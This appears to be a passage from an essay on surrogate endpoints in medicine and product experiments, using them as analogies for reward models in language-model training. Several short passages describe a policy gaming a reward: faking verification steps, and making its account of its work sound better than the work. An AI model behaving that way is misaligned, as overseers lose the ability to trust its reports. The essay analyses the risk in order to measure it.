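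Besides changing cholesterol, torcetrapib raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mmHg and increased aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. Fleming and Powers suggest that these effects may explain the deaths. However, ACC's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) reports that patients whose blood pressure rose more had a lower death rate than those whose blood pressure rose less. Blood pressure is therefore not an adequate explanation by itself. It may still have contributed, because patients who respond differently to a drug may also differ in how ill they are.

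Another CETP inhibitor, evacetrapib, provided a cleaner test because it lacked torcetrapib's known side effects on blood pressure and aldosterone. *Evacetrapib and Cardiovascular Outcomes in High-Risk Vascular Disease* (Lincoff, Nicholls and colleagues, 2017) reports a randomised trial of 12,092 patients. Evacetrapib raised HDL cholesterol by 133.2% and lowered LDL cholesterol by 31.1%. Over a median of 26 months of treatment, 12.9% of patients on evacetrapib and 12.8% of those on placebo had a major cardiovascular event.

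Off-target harm therefore cannot be the whole explanation. If raising HDL cholesterol prevented heart attacks in proportion to the correlation seen in the population, evacetrapib should have had a large effect. HDL cholesterol is probably mostly off the causal path to heart attacks, as CD4 counts are off the path to a baby's infection. The LDL result is harder to interpret, because two years may be too short to see the benefit. A fourth drug of this type, anacetrapib, reduced major coronary events by 9% in a four-year trial of about 30,000 patients.

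Fleming and Powers use torcetrapib to warn against "bridging", which means validating a surrogate with one class of drug and then relying on it for another. Developers do the same if they test a reward model on policies trained with one method and then use its scores to judge a policy trained with another.

### Voxelotor and haemoglobin

A more recent case is voxelotor, which Pfizer sold as Oxbryta for sickle cell disease, an inherited condition in which abnormal haemoglobin makes red blood cells stiff and sickle-shaped. The cells break down early, which causes anaemia, and they block small blood vessels, which causes episodes of severe pain. Voxelotor helps haemoglobin hold on to oxygen, and haemoglobin that carries oxygen doesn't deform the cells.

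In the main trial before approval, haemoglobin rose by more than 1 g/dL in 51% of patients on the higher dose and 7% of those on placebo. The FDA approved voxelotor for people aged 12 and over in 2019, and for children aged 4 to 11 in 2021. Both were accelerated approvals. FDA's *Oxbryta (voxelotor) by Pfizer* explains that such approvals require only a surrogate or intermediate endpoint that is reasonably likely to predict a clinical benefit. Pfizer still had to confirm a benefit in further trials.

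Pfizer withdrew voxelotor worldwide in September 2024. The FDA reported more deaths on voxelotor than on placebo in post-approval trials, and more pain crises among patients taking it in two registry studies. According to the *MARAC Statement* (2024) from SCDAA, a US sickle cell organisation, one trial of children at raised risk of stroke had eight deaths on voxelotor and two in the comparison group. The European Medicines Agency said another trial had more deaths than expected, in an announcement quoted in Patient Worthy's *Pfizer Withdraws Sickle Cell Drug Oxbryta Following Clinical Trial Deaths* (2024).

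This evidence is weaker than the evidence against encainide and flecainide. If two equal-sized groups had the same risk, chance alone would split ten deaths at least as unevenly as eight to two about 11% of the time. The registries also did not assign treatment at random, so sicker patients may have been more likely to receive the drug. Pfizer still concluded that the drug's benefits no longer outweighed its risks, and a rise in haemoglobin was a weak reason to accept possible extra deaths.

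No one has established a mechanism. One suspicion is that haemoglobin that holds oxygen more tightly releases less of it, so a patient could have more haemoglobin without more oxygen reaching the tissues. If so, the drug changed what the haemoglobin measurement indicates, as fluoride may have done with bone density. Similarly, a policy trained with a reward model that gives credit for checking one's work could learn to write "let me verify this" and repeat the calculation without really checking it.

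### Ezetimibe and a missed benefit

A surrogate can also wrongly suggest that a treatment doesn't work. Ezetimibe blocks cholesterol absorption in the gut. Regulators approved it, alone and combined with the statin simvastatin, because it lowers LDL cholesterol. The ENHANCE trial then tested whether adding it to simvastatin slowed the thickening of artery walls in 720 people with inherited high cholesterol. After two years, people taking both drugs had much lower LDL cholesterol than those taking simvastatin alone. But their artery walls had thickened by 0.011 mm, compared with 0.006 mm on simvastatin alone, a difference consistent with chance.

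The result, published in 2008, led many cardiologists to doubt that ezetimibe helped patients. Fleming and Powers wrote in 2012 that data from three large trials suggested more cancer deaths with the combination. The IMPROVE-IT trial, published in 2015, followed 18,144 patients who had recently had a heart attack or unstable angina. Over seven years, 32.7% of those on the combination had a major cardiovascular event, compared with 34.7% on simvastatin alone. The trial found no increase in cancer and no reduction in deaths with the combination.

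The most likely reason for the failure in ENHANCE is that the measurement had little room to improve. Most participants had already taken statins, and their artery walls were fairly thin at the start. A reward model can have the same problem if it already gives nearly every solution a score close to 1. Further training might then raise the pass rate without visibly raising the score.

LDL cholesterol, the surrogate used for approval, correctly predicted fewer cardiovascular events. The artery-wall measure did not, although it seemed closer to the disease, so a surrogate's apparent closeness to the outcome is not a reliable guide to how well it predicts that outcome.

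### HIV viral load

HIV viral load, the amount of virus in the blood, is probably the best-known successful surrogate. *Need for better reporting of trials with surrogate endpoints* (Ciani, Manyara and Taylor, 2022) lists it as a substitute for the development of AIDS, among the surrogates that US and European regulators have used to license drugs. AIDS usually takes years to develop in untreated people, and effective treatment makes it rare, so trials that waited for it would have long delayed new drugs.

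The case for using viral load as a surrogate rests partly on biology. The virus causes the disease by destroying immune cells, and antiretroviral drugs work by stopping it from multiplying, so viral load is on the causal path of both the illness and the treatment. There is also trial evidence. In a pooled analysis of 16 trials of early antiretroviral drugs, a tenfold fall in viral load after 24 weeks was associated with roughly half the risk of AIDS or death. This was mainly evidence about individual patients. Two treatment comparisons could show similar effects on viral load but different effects on AIDS and death, so even viral load was an imperfect surrogate.

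Fleming and Powers divide endpoints into four levels, from direct measures of health to markers that only correlate with it. They put viral load on the third level, for surrogates reasonably likely to predict a benefit, and only if a drug's effect on it is large and lasting. Modern drug combinations meet that condition because they can keep the virus below the limit of detection for years. A modest short-term difference in viral load between two drugs would be much weaker evidence.

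The benefit of a higher CD4 count can depend on the treatment that raised it. CD4 counts predict which people with HIV will become ill, and antiretroviral drugs raise them, but Fleming and Powers still put them on the lowest level of their hierarchy of endpoints. In the ESPRIT trial of 4,111 people with HIV, adding interleukin-2 to antiretroviral drugs raised the average count by about 160 cells per mm³ but did not reduce serious infections or deaths. The extra cells apparently did not protect patients as well as cells that recovered because the virus was under control.

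The closest equivalent of viral load for a reward model would be a score for something that directly determines whether the answer is right, such as whether each line of algebra follows from the last. A large, lasting rise in such a score would be more convincing than a small rise in a score for general quality.

### Recurrence in colon cancer

After surgeons remove a colon tumour, patients often receive adjuvant chemotherapy to kill any remaining cancer cells. The true endpoint is survival, usually over at least five years. The surrogate is disease-free survival, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies. Most recurrences happen within three years, so trials that use the surrogate can finish about two years sooner.

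The evidence that disease-free survival is a good surrogate for overall survival is unusually strong. A 2005 pooled analysis covered 18 trials and 20,898 patients. Treatments' effects on the two endpoints correlated at 0.92, and in 23 of 25 comparisons both endpoints led to the same conclusion about whether the treatments differed. Fleming and Powers count disease-free survival as a validated surrogate, but only for treatments based on the drug 5-fluorouracil. DeMets, Psaty and Fleming repeat this limit in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* and add that a surrogate may not carry over even to another drug in the same class.

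Disease-free survival has an advantage over most surrogates because it counts deaths as well as recurrences. It therefore includes part of the true endpoint, so some agreement between the two is inevitable. The rest of the agreement arose largely because patients whose cancer returned usually died soon afterwards, typically after about a year in the older trials.

Newer drugs and surgery have since extended life after recurrence, so preventing a recurrence adds fewer five-year survivors. Suppose a treatment prevents five recurrences per 100 patients, each of which would have occurred two years after surgery, and the patients spared a recurrence all survive to five years. If half of the patients still alive after a recurrence die each year, 12.5% are alive at five years, and the treatment adds about 4.4 survivors per 100 patients. If half die every two years instead, 35% are alive at five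 years, and the treatment adds only about 3.2. A trial would need roughly 1.8 times as many patients to detect the smaller difference.

When patients live longer after a recurrence, recurrence predicts five-year survival less well, even if the treatment prevents just as many recurrences. Researchers simulated longer survival after recurrence in the pooled trial data and concluded that trials would need six or seven years of follow-up to show the effect on survival. Improvements in other parts of care can therefore weaken a surrogate even when the surrogate and the treatment under study stay the same.

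The same could happen to a reward model that detects mistakes in a solution. At first, most solutions with a mistake may fail. As the policy learns to notice and correct its mistakes, more of those solutions will pass, and a penalty for each mistake will predict the final result less accurately.

### How often surrogates mislead

Individual cases cannot show how common these failures are, because researchers remember the striking ones. A review of cardiovascular research looked for trials in leading medical journals that had used a surrogate as their primary endpoint, and then searched for later trials that tested the same treatments on clinical outcomes. It found 220 surrogate trials, of which 157 had positive results. Only 59 of the 220 had a later outcome trial:

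| Surrogate result | Later outcome trial | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Confirmed the benefit | 24 |
| Positive | Found no benefit | 20 |
| Negative | Found a benefit | 3 |
| Other combinations | | 12 |

Follow-up trials confirmed 55% of the 44 positive surrogate results they tested. This is not an estimate for surrogates in general, because the other 113 positive results had no outcome trial. If all of those treatments worked, the surrogates would have been right in 87% of the positive trials, and if none did, in only 15%.

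Treatments are not chosen at random for outcome trials. Companies have more reason to pay for a trial when the earlier evidence is strong, which would make the 55% too high. The figure would be too low if doctors and regulators demand trials of drugs they have doubts about, as they may. Some of the 20 contradictions may also be due to wrong results in the outcome trials. The evacetrapib investigators, for instance, designed their trial to have an 84% chance of detecting the benefit they hoped for, so it would have missed a real benefit of that size about one time in six.

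The selection is more severe after a negative result. At most 15 of the 63 surrogate trials without a positive result had a follow-up. Companies usually abandon a drug that fails on its surrogate, so nobody learns whether it would have helped, and the three known missed benefits are likely an undercount. Developers create the same blind spot if they run the full set of tests only on the versions of a policy with the highest reward-model scores. Also testing a random sample of the low-scoring versions would be much cheaper for them than an outcome trial is for a drug company.

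Selection also exaggerates effects on the surrogate itself. Researchers compared trials that supported drug approvals with later trials of the same drugs using the same surrogates. For 12 matched pairs with yes-or-no surrogates, the odds ratios from the approval trials were on average 50% more favourable than those from the later trials. The 31 pairs with continuous surrogates showed no such difference. The samples are small, but a drug is more likely to be approved after a lucky trial, just as the best of 20 checkpoints probably owes part of its high score to chance.

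*Surrogate endpoints in trials* reports that trials with surrogate primary outcomes found larger benefits than trials that measured outcomes important to patients, with odds ratios that differed by a factor of 1.46. This does not prove that the surrogate results were wrong, because a treatment can have a larger effect on a laboratory value than on survival. The error is treating the size of the effect on the surrogate as the size of the benefit to patients.

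### Surrogates accepted by the FDA

According to *Clinical drug trials in general practice*, the FDA relied on surrogate outcomes alone for every diabetes drug it approved between 2003 and 2013. Only a quarter of the approvals for diabetes and chronic lung disease in that period included a discussion of why the surrogate was appropriate.

The FDA approved the diabetes drug rosiglitazone in 1999 because it lowered blood sugar. Later trials found that it did not reduce cardiovascular risk and that it increased hospital admissions for heart failure. HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, was never good at predicting cardiovascular outcomes, but Fleming and Powers regard it as a validated surrogate for damage to small blood vessels, such as those in the eyes and kidneys.

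The FDA publishes a table of surrogates that it has accepted or would accept. In 2024, researchers examined 37 of them for chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22, they found no meta-analysis testing whether effects on the surrogate predicted effects on clinical outcomes. Those surrogates may still be valid, but they lacked the kind of published evidence that exists for blood pressure. MDedge reports that a 2020 study found that the cancer surrogates in the table either had not been tested this way or had proved to be weak predictors. The FDA had accepted them for regular approvals as well as accelerated ones.

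Cancer trials often use progression-free survival, the time until a tumour grows or the patient dies. In a trial of everolimus for advanced breast cancer, the drug delayed progression by 6.5 months but did not demonstrably extend life. *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* suggests that missing data may have contributed to this discrepancy. If the frailest patients leave the treatment group early because of side effects, those who remain will seem to do better than the whole group would have. A reward model's average score can be biased in the same way if an evaluation leaves out rollouts that time out.

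A regulator who relies on tumour shrinkage might also reject a drug that extends life. This can happen with checkpoint inhibitors, which help the immune system attack tumours and often have long-term effects that short-term measures miss. DeMets and colleagues discuss an analysis of 24 trials of these drugs, in which the correlation between effects on tumour shrinkage and effects on survival was 0.57. The correlation between effects on progression-free survival and effects on survival was 0.42 (95% interval 0.04 to 0.81).

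Surrogates also leave regulators with less information about harm. Trials that use them are smaller and shorter, so they are less likely to reveal rare or delayed side effects. Fleming and Powers give the example of natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis that the FDA approved because it reduced relapses in the short term. Doctors later discovered that it could cause an often fatal brain infection. Regulators then had to weigh that risk without knowing whether the drug delayed permanent disability.

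## Validation studies of scores outside medicine

Outside medicine, researchers can often record both a score and the outcome it is supposed to predict for hundreds of cases, or even hundreds of experiments. Psychologists have done this with expert judgements, software researchers with automated judges of code, and internet companies with early signs of whether customers will stay. Apart from one study of newspaper discounts, the researchers did not optimise anything against the score, so their results show how well it predicted the outcome before anyone had a reason to exploit it.

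### Models of human judges

By 1970, a decade of research had shown that a simple weighted sum of the evidence could predict many experts' judgements about as well as the experts could repeat them. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, asked whether such a formula could also be more accurate than the expert it imitated.

The experts were 29 clinical psychologists. Each rated 861 psychiatric patients on a scale from least to most psychotic, using only the patient's 11 scores on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. Hospitals and clinics had already diagnosed every patient as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear regression that predicted the psychologist's ratings from the 11 scores. The regression never used the diagnoses. He then compared both the ratings and the regression's predictions with the diagnoses:

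| Predictor | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Typical model of a psychologist | 0.31 |
| Average rating of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Model of that average rating | 0.33 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Best linear combination of the 11 scores | 0.46 |

The typical model was slightly more accurate than the typical psychologist, although it had learned only from the psychologist's ratings. The result also held when Goldberg fitted the models to a small set and tested them on new cases.

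His explanation is that people are inconsistent. A tired or distracted psychologist may rate the same profile differently on different days, and this random variation can only make the ratings less accurate. A regression keeps the weight that the psychologist usually gives to each score and removes the variation. But it also removes any sound judgement that a weighted sum cannot express, such as noticing that two scores matter only in combination. The net effect on the correlation is

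G R_e (1 − R_s) − C √(1 − R_e²) √(1 − R_s²)

R_e measures how well a weighted sum of the scores predicts the diagnosis, and R_s measures how well a weighted sum of the scores predicts the psychologist's ratings. G is the correlation between those two weighted sums, and C is the correlation between what they leave unexplained. For the typical psychologist, the model gained about 0.072 and lost about 0.046. Averaging 29 people's ratings had already removed most of the inconsistency, so modelling the average gained only about 0.036 and lost about 0.052.

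Removing inconsistency may not fully explain the models' advantage over judges. In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, Dawes (1972) reported that even linear models with random weights can outperform real judges. If so, some of the advantage comes from adding up sensibly coded evidence in any reasonable proportions, and copying an expert's weights matters less than Goldberg's account suggests.

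Later researchers pooled many studies that used Goldberg's kind of analysis. Karelaia and Hogarth's *Determinants of linear judgment* (2007) found that people's judgements were fairly accurate on average, and about equally accurate in the laboratory and in the field. It also examined when a model is more likely to beat the judge. The version published in 2008 covers 249 task environments and about five decades of research. However, *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* argues that earlier meta-analyses did not properly correct for measurement error and other features of study design, which may have distorted their estimates.

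A reward model trained on human ratings could improve on the raters as Goldberg describes. A reward model trained on a program's verdicts has much less room to improve on them, because they are already consistent. Goldberg proposed his method only for cases where outcome data are unavailable, and otherwise recommended fitting a formula directly to the outcomes. The last row of the table shows how much more accurate that could be.

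### Adding a score to what is already known

A score can predict an outcome well and still be useless if it only repeats information people already have. Psychologists call the improvement in prediction over existing information incremental validity, and since the 1960s they have used it to decide whether a new test is worth giving.

*Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied this standard to language models that judge the work of AI agents. The agents had to write regression tests, which detect a particular bug. Each agent received a copy of a software project with an unfixed bug, a description of the bug, and tools for reading the code and running candidate tests. Three models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters (4B, 8B and 14B), made 1,255 attempts at 158 tasks from seven Python projects.

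Such a test should fail because of the bug. The visible result was whether the submitted test ran on the buggy code and, if so, whether it failed. But a test can also fail for other reasons, such as a mistake in the test itself. The researchers therefore reran each test with material that neither the agents nor the judges had seen. To meet the hidden endpoint, a test had to pass once the real fix was in place, give the same result when repeated, and still fail after an unrelated change to the code.

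Of the 722 submitted tests that ran and failed on the buggy code, only 208 (16.6% of all attempts) satisfied the hidden endpoint. The visible result was necessary but not sufficient for success, so a judge could still add information.

Each judge read the record of an attempt and rated it from 1 to 5 on five aspects of quality, and the average was its score. Let V be the visible result, C the cost of the attempt (such as its length and running time), S the judge's score and E the hidden endpoint. The score's incremental value is

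Δ(S) = AUC(E | V, C, S) − AUC(E | V, C)

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a prediction ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Each term in the formula is the AUC of a statistical model that predicts E from the listed variables. The researchers fitted these models on six projects and tested them on the seventh, repeating this with each project as the test set.

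If E were the visible result itself, Δ(S) would be 0, because a score adds nothing about a verdict that is already known.

| Judge | AUC of the score alone | Gain over visible result and cost | Gain with counters also included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 0.642 | 0.014 | 0.010 |
| 8B | 0.676 | 0.020 | 0.006 |
| 14B | 0.665 | 0.023 | 0.008 |
| 14B, reasoning before it scores | 0.700 | 0.018 | 0.010 |
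| 32B | 0.728 | 0.050 | 0.020 |

All five scores were better than guessing, but only the 32B judge's score detectably improved on predictions from the visible result and cost (95% interval 0.013 to 0.095). The 32B judge also beat each smaller judge on the same attempts. Letting the 14B judge reason first made its score more accurate but did not increase what the score added to the visible result and cost. A 27B judge from another model family gained 0.049, almost the same as the 32B judge, while smaller judges from that family gained almost nothing.

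Goldberg's explanation does not account for the weakness of the smaller judges. Averaging three noisy scores from the 14B judge gave a gain of 0.021, compared with 0.023 for its usual single score. The judge was already fairly consistent, and most of what it measured was available from the visible result and the cost.

### Whether simple counts could replace the judge

In the last column of the table, Yan and colleagues add eight simple measures they call behavioural counters, including how many files the agent read, how often it searched and whether it ever ran its own test. The 32B judge's gain then fell to 0.020 (95% interval −0.001 to 0.048). The researchers conclude that simple counts can recover most of what the judge adds.

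Their AUCs do not support this conclusion very well:

| Information available | AUC without the judge's score | AUC with it |
|---|---|---|
| Visible result | 0.668 | 0.820 |
| Visible result and cost | 0.826 | 0.876 |
| Visible result, cost and counters | 0.827 | 0.847 |

Adding the counters raised the AUC without the judge by only 0.001, from 0.826. If they contained the judge's information, it should have risen towards 0.876. The judge's gain shrank because the model with its score got worse, perhaps because the relation between the counters and success differed between projects. Cost is a better example of an easily obtained substitute, because adding it raised the AUC without the judge from 0.668 to 0.826 and reduced the judge's gain from 0.152 to 0.050.

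The evidence also comes from a narrow set of projects. Two of the seven supplied 91% of the successful tests and two supplied none, so the study provides little information about how well the judge's score would transfer to other software.

### Where the judge helped

The 32B judge improved predictions most where the visible result was least predictive. On attempts by the 4B agent, the visible result and cost had an AUC of only 0.652, and adding the judge raised it by 0.110. On attempts by the 8B and 14B agents, the AUC was already above 0.83, and the judge raised it by 0.020 and 0.012 respectively, neither clearly different from zero.

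Among the 722 tests that had the same visible result, which was that they ran and failed, the judge's score raised the AUC from 0.644 to 0.746. Of the tests with above-median scores, 42.0% satisfied the hidden endpoint, compared with 17.2% of the rest. These tests resemble a GRPO group in which every rollout gets the same reward, and the result is some evidence that a score can distinguish between attempts that get the same result from a check.

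But GRPO compares attempts at the same problem, and a judge can do well on a mixed set just by giving higher scores to attempts at easy problems. A better test uses pairs of attempts by the same agent at the same task with the same visible result, where only one attempt satisfied the hidden endpoint. The judge gave the better attempt a higher score in 26 of the 46 such pairs, a lower score in 9 and an equal score in 11. That is better than chance, but the sample is small. When the researchers used the score to choose the best of several attempts at a task, they gained almost nothing.

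The study also shows that the AUC of a judge's score alone can easily overstate how much the judge adds to what a developer already knows. When the researchers gave the 32B judge the visible result, that AUC rose from 0.728 to 0.831, but the judge's gain over the visible result and cost rose only from 0.050 to 0.056. Most of the increase in AUC came from information the developer already had. The AUC of an outcome reward model can easily mislead in the same way, because the model is trained on the check's verdicts.

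### Early results in 200 Netflix experiments

All of this is unit-level evidence. Trial-level evidence requires many experiments that recorded both the score and the outcome.

Internet companies constantly run A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions of a product. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used 200 tests of Netflix's personalisation algorithms, with 1,098 new versions in all. The outcome was a daily measure of user behaviour, averaged over 63 days. The score was a surrogate index, a prediction of that average from the first 14 days of data.

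The index and the 63-day result led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. Much of this agreement concerns versions that had no detectable effect. The 63-day result was not statistically significant for about 79% of versions, so a rule that never found an effect would have agreed with it 79% of the time. (The index found no significant effect for about 86.5% of versions. That difference alone implies disagreement on at least 7.5% of them, so 95% seems slightly too high.)

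Comparing launch decisions is more informative. Suppose Netflix launches a version only if it has a significant positive effect. Of the versions that would launch based on the index, 79% would also launch based on the 63-day result (precision). Of the versions that would launch based on the 63-day result, 65% would also launch based on the index (recall). None of the versions that would launch based on the index turned out to be significantly harmful.

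Missing a third of the good versions may be acceptable if shorter tests let Netflix run more tests. Zhang and colleagues calculate that about 53% more tests would make up for the misses, while two-week tests could increase capacity by up to 300%. This assumes that the additional ideas are as good as the existing ones and that testing them costs little.

Part of the agreement also comes from the study's design. The first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average, and both measures come from the same users, so a group that happens to contain keen viewers looks good on both. However, the 63-day result is noisy, and some of the apparent errors in the index may be errors in that result.

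Other companies' experience is broadly similar. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities. Most did not think that effects commonly change sign between the short and the long run. They also found it hard to improve on an early measurement of the outcome itself, which suggests that a more elaborate prediction often adds little.

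The exceptions tended to involve the quality of content, pricing and aggressive attempts to raise revenue. Facebook, for example, removed some quality terms, including one aimed at clickbait, from the formula that ranked posts for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures, so an early measure of activity would have favoured the change, but after two years they were less active.

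### Choosing actions with a predicted outcome

Netflix used the index to evaluate changes that engineers had already designed. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020) went further by using a predicted outcome to learn which action to take. They worked with the *Boston Globe*, which wanted to maximize long-term revenue by choosing which digital subscribers to offer a discount.

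In an experiment with about 45,000 subscribers, the newspaper gave 806 of them a lower price for eight weeks, $4.99 a week instead of $6.93. The researchers then learned targeting rules, which use a subscriber's characteristics to decide whether to offer the discount. They learned them from three kinds of outcome:

- a surrogate index that predicted 18-month revenue from six months of payments and reading
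- revenue in the first one to six months
- actual revenue over 18 months

They evaluated all the rules on actual 18-month revenue from subscribers they had set aside. The rule learned from the six-month index earned significantly more than offering no discounts, but the rules learned from short-term revenue did not. A discount costs money immediately and pays off only if the subscriber stays longer, so early revenue can miss much of the benefit. An index that used only the first month of data also failed, probably because the discount was still running and nobody had yet reacted to the return of the full price.

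The index-based rule earned $8 less per subscriber than the rule learned from actual revenue, with a 95% interval from $24 less to $5 more. The two rules made the same choice for 72% of subscribers. Sigerson and colleagues note that this comparison had low statistical power, so the true loss from using the index may be larger than $8 per subscriber.

The index worked partly because choosing the best action doesn't require an accurate estimate of its effect. If a discount would raise revenue from a subscriber by $20 and the index predicts a rise of $60, the rule still makes the right choice. It loses money only when the error changes which action looks best, and the loss is then the true difference in revenue between the two actions. Similarly, a reward model that exaggerates how much better a right answer is than a wrong one still leads to the right choice, because it ranks them in the right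 order.

This study comes closer to training than the others because the researchers optimised a rule against a score and then measured the true outcome. But the rule could only give or withhold one discount, so it could not, for example, write to subscribers or redesign the website in ways that increased reading without increasing loyalty. A language model chooses among an enormous number of possible texts, so it has far more opportunities to find one that the score overrates.

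### Why trends across people can mislead

The surrogate index learns from differences between people, and treatment effects may not follow the same pattern. Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, examined 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash. If the index's assumptions held and the relations were linear, the same formula should predict later outcomes from earlier outcomes and later treatment effects from earlier treatment effects. The two formulas differed clearly (p = 0.000023).

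One proposed method uses past experiments to predict a new treatment's long-term effect from the early and late effects of similar treatments. This is similar to the trial-level approach in medicine. It requires many long experiments, which few companies have.

### Deciding when a score can replace a live test

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies trial-level surrogacy to products that use language models. Before changing a prompt or replacing a model, a company can score the new outputs on a fixed set of tasks. It then has to decide whether the change in score justifies releasing the new version without a live test on users.

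Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, proves that unit-level and trial-level validity are logically independent. In the notation used for clinical trials, suppose that in experiment i

S = δ_i Z + noise

T = b_i S + noise

The treatment affects T only through S, so every experiment satisfies Prentice's full-capture condition. In experiment i, the treatment changes S by δ_i and T by b_i δ_i. Suppose δ_i is either 1 or 2 and, for each value, b_i is such that T rises by 1 in half of the experiments and falls by 1 in the other half. Then knowing that a new treatment raised S by 2 does not help predict whether it helped or harmed, because S has opposite effects on T in different experiments.

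The reverse can also happen. Suppose the treatment in experiment i raises both S and T by δ_i, but the noise in S is unrelated to the noise in T. The effect on S then equals the effect on T in every experiment. But S does not capture the treatment's effect within any of them, because treated people still have better outcomes than untreated people with the same S. A reward model could therefore rank individual solutions poorly and still rank training changes well, or the other way round.

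### How noise hides or creates a relation

Measurement error makes a trial-level relation look weaker than it is. In Schultzberg's main example, the true effects on the score and on the outcome have an R² of 0.6. The true effects on the score have a variance of 4 across changes, and measurement error adds 1, so 80% of the observed variance is real. For the outcome, the true effects and the measurement error each have a variance of 0.09, so 50% is real. The R² that a company would observe is

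0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

Subtracting the known error variances corrects for this bias. In simulations with 200 past changes, it removed most of the bias, though the estimates were still imprecise when the data were very noisy.

The problem would be serious for reward models because many training changes have small effects. Measuring the pass rate with 1,000 attempts before a change and 1,000 after gives a standard error of 2.2 points for the effect. If the true effects also had a standard deviation of 2.2 points, half of the observed variance would be noise. If half of the variance in the measured score changes were noise too, a true R² of 0.6 would appear as 0.15.

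Noise has the opposite effect when the score and the outcome share it. Schultzberg's corrected estimate averaged 0.86 instead of 0.6 when the two measurement errors had a correlation of 0.3, and 0.98 when the correlation was 0.5. A company can introduce shared noise by scoring the same user sessions it uses to measure the outcome, and developers can introduce it by scoring and checking the same rollouts.

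Combining different kinds of change can also create a correlation between score and outcome that does not exist within any one kind. Schultzberg constructs two groups of changes, each with an R² of 0, whose combined R² is 0.81. One group has large positive effects on both the score and the outcome, and the other has large negative effects on both. The score distinguishes the groups but does not predict the outcome within either. Similarly, a reward model may give higher scores to a strong language model than to a weak one even if its scores don't show which of two similar checkpoints is better.

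### Judges that treat two versions differently

A language model judge can also be more accurate on one version's outputs than on the other's. Suppose a judge passes 90% of good outputs and rejects 95% of bad ones from both versions. If a change raises the true share of good outputs from 63% to 65%, the judge passes 58.55% of outputs before the change and 60.25% after it. The measured improvement is in the right direction, but it is 1.70 percentage points instead of 2.

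Now suppose that the new version writes in a different style and the judge recognises only 87% of its good outputs:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Good outputs | 63% | 65% |
| Good outputs that the judge recognises | 90% | 87% |
| Bad outputs that the judge passes by mistake | 5% | 5% |
| All outputs that the judge passes | 58.55% | 58.30% |

A real improvement of 2 points now looks like a loss of 0.25 points. Scoring more outputs makes this wrong estimate more precise. If the judge instead scored the new style more leniently, a change that made the outputs worse could look like an improvement.

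People can detect the problem by labelling samples of outputs from both versions and comparing the judge's accuracy on each. In training, developers could get these labels with little effort from a program that checks answers, if they trust its results.

### A rule that sent every headline to a live test

Schultzberg turns the estimated relation into a decision rule. A company releases a change without a live test if the chance that the change fails to help users is at most some limit, such as 10%. The company drops the change if the chance that it helps is at most that same limit, and otherwise runs a live test. The rule assumes that true effects follow a normal distribution and that new changes resemble past ones.

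Under this rule, even a fairly good score is usually not enough to decide without a live test. In the main example, with a true R² of 0.6 and a limit of 10%, the company would release a change if its score rose by at least 2.94 points and drop it if the score fell by at least 3.02. About 80% of cases would fall between these thresholds and still need a live test.

Schultzberg also tried the rule on real experiments by Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for the same article. A language model rated how clearly each headline described what readers would get, and the outcome was the share of people who clicked. Across 183 headline changes, the R² was only 0.023 after correction for noise. Under the rule, a new headline could be released without a live test only if its rating rose by at least 134 points. The scale had only 100 points, so all 183 changes needed a live test.

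The failure is not very surprising, because a clear headline may give readers less reason to click. Both effects were measured fairly precisely, with about 93% of the variance in the ratings' effects and 74% in the clicks' effects being real rather than noise. More data would not have helped much, because the ratings measured something other than what made people click.

### When people start acting on the score

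None of these studies can show how a score would behave once a policy is trained on it. Their estimates come from attempts, headlines and product changes that people or models produced for other reasons. Training makes high-scoring outputs more common, including those that score higher than they should.

In Yan and colleagues' study, the AUC of the 32B judge's score fell only from 0.728 to 0.718 when the researchers hid all the agent's tool output and left only the agent's own account of its work. The researchers warn that the judge may be relying on that account. Unlike the agents in the study, a policy trained on the judge's score would gain by making its account sound better than its work. The AUC from the original attempts cannot be used to estimate how much accuracy the judge would then lose.

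People can break the relation between an early measure and a later outcome in the same way. In an example from Sigerson and colleagues, a company finds that users who are active after 7 days also tend to be active after 60. If it then sends everyone a notification every 7 days, it can raise 7-day activity without making the product more useful.

Schultzberg simulated what happens when a company relies on such a score. At first, the score predicted the outcome well enough that at most 10% of releases failed to help, as the release rule was designed to guarantee. Then the relation changed so that large improvements in the true score no longer brought better outcomes, and the share of releases that failed to help rose to 31%. The company ran live tests only on changes with moderate scores, and monitoring those tests detected the problem in 1.7% of simulations. Testing a random 40% of the changes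 that the rule would have released detected it in 96%.

Unlike this company, developers who check every rollout can see whether high-scoring rollouts still pass as often as before. But this works only for failures that the check can detect. If the policy learns to write regression tests that fail on the buggy code for the wrong reason, both the judge's score and the visible result may improve while the hidden endpoint gets worse. To measure that, developers have to train one policy with the score and another without it, then compare them on a result that neither training run used.

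## Training experiments that add a learned score to the checked result

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) ran an early comparison of training with and without a learned score. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model from Alibaba, with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a value model. Every run rewarded correct final answers, and some runs added the score of an outcome or process reward model. Both reward models learned from checked answers. To label a step for the process reward model, a larger model completed the solution eight times from that point, and the step counted as correct if at least one completion reached the right answer.

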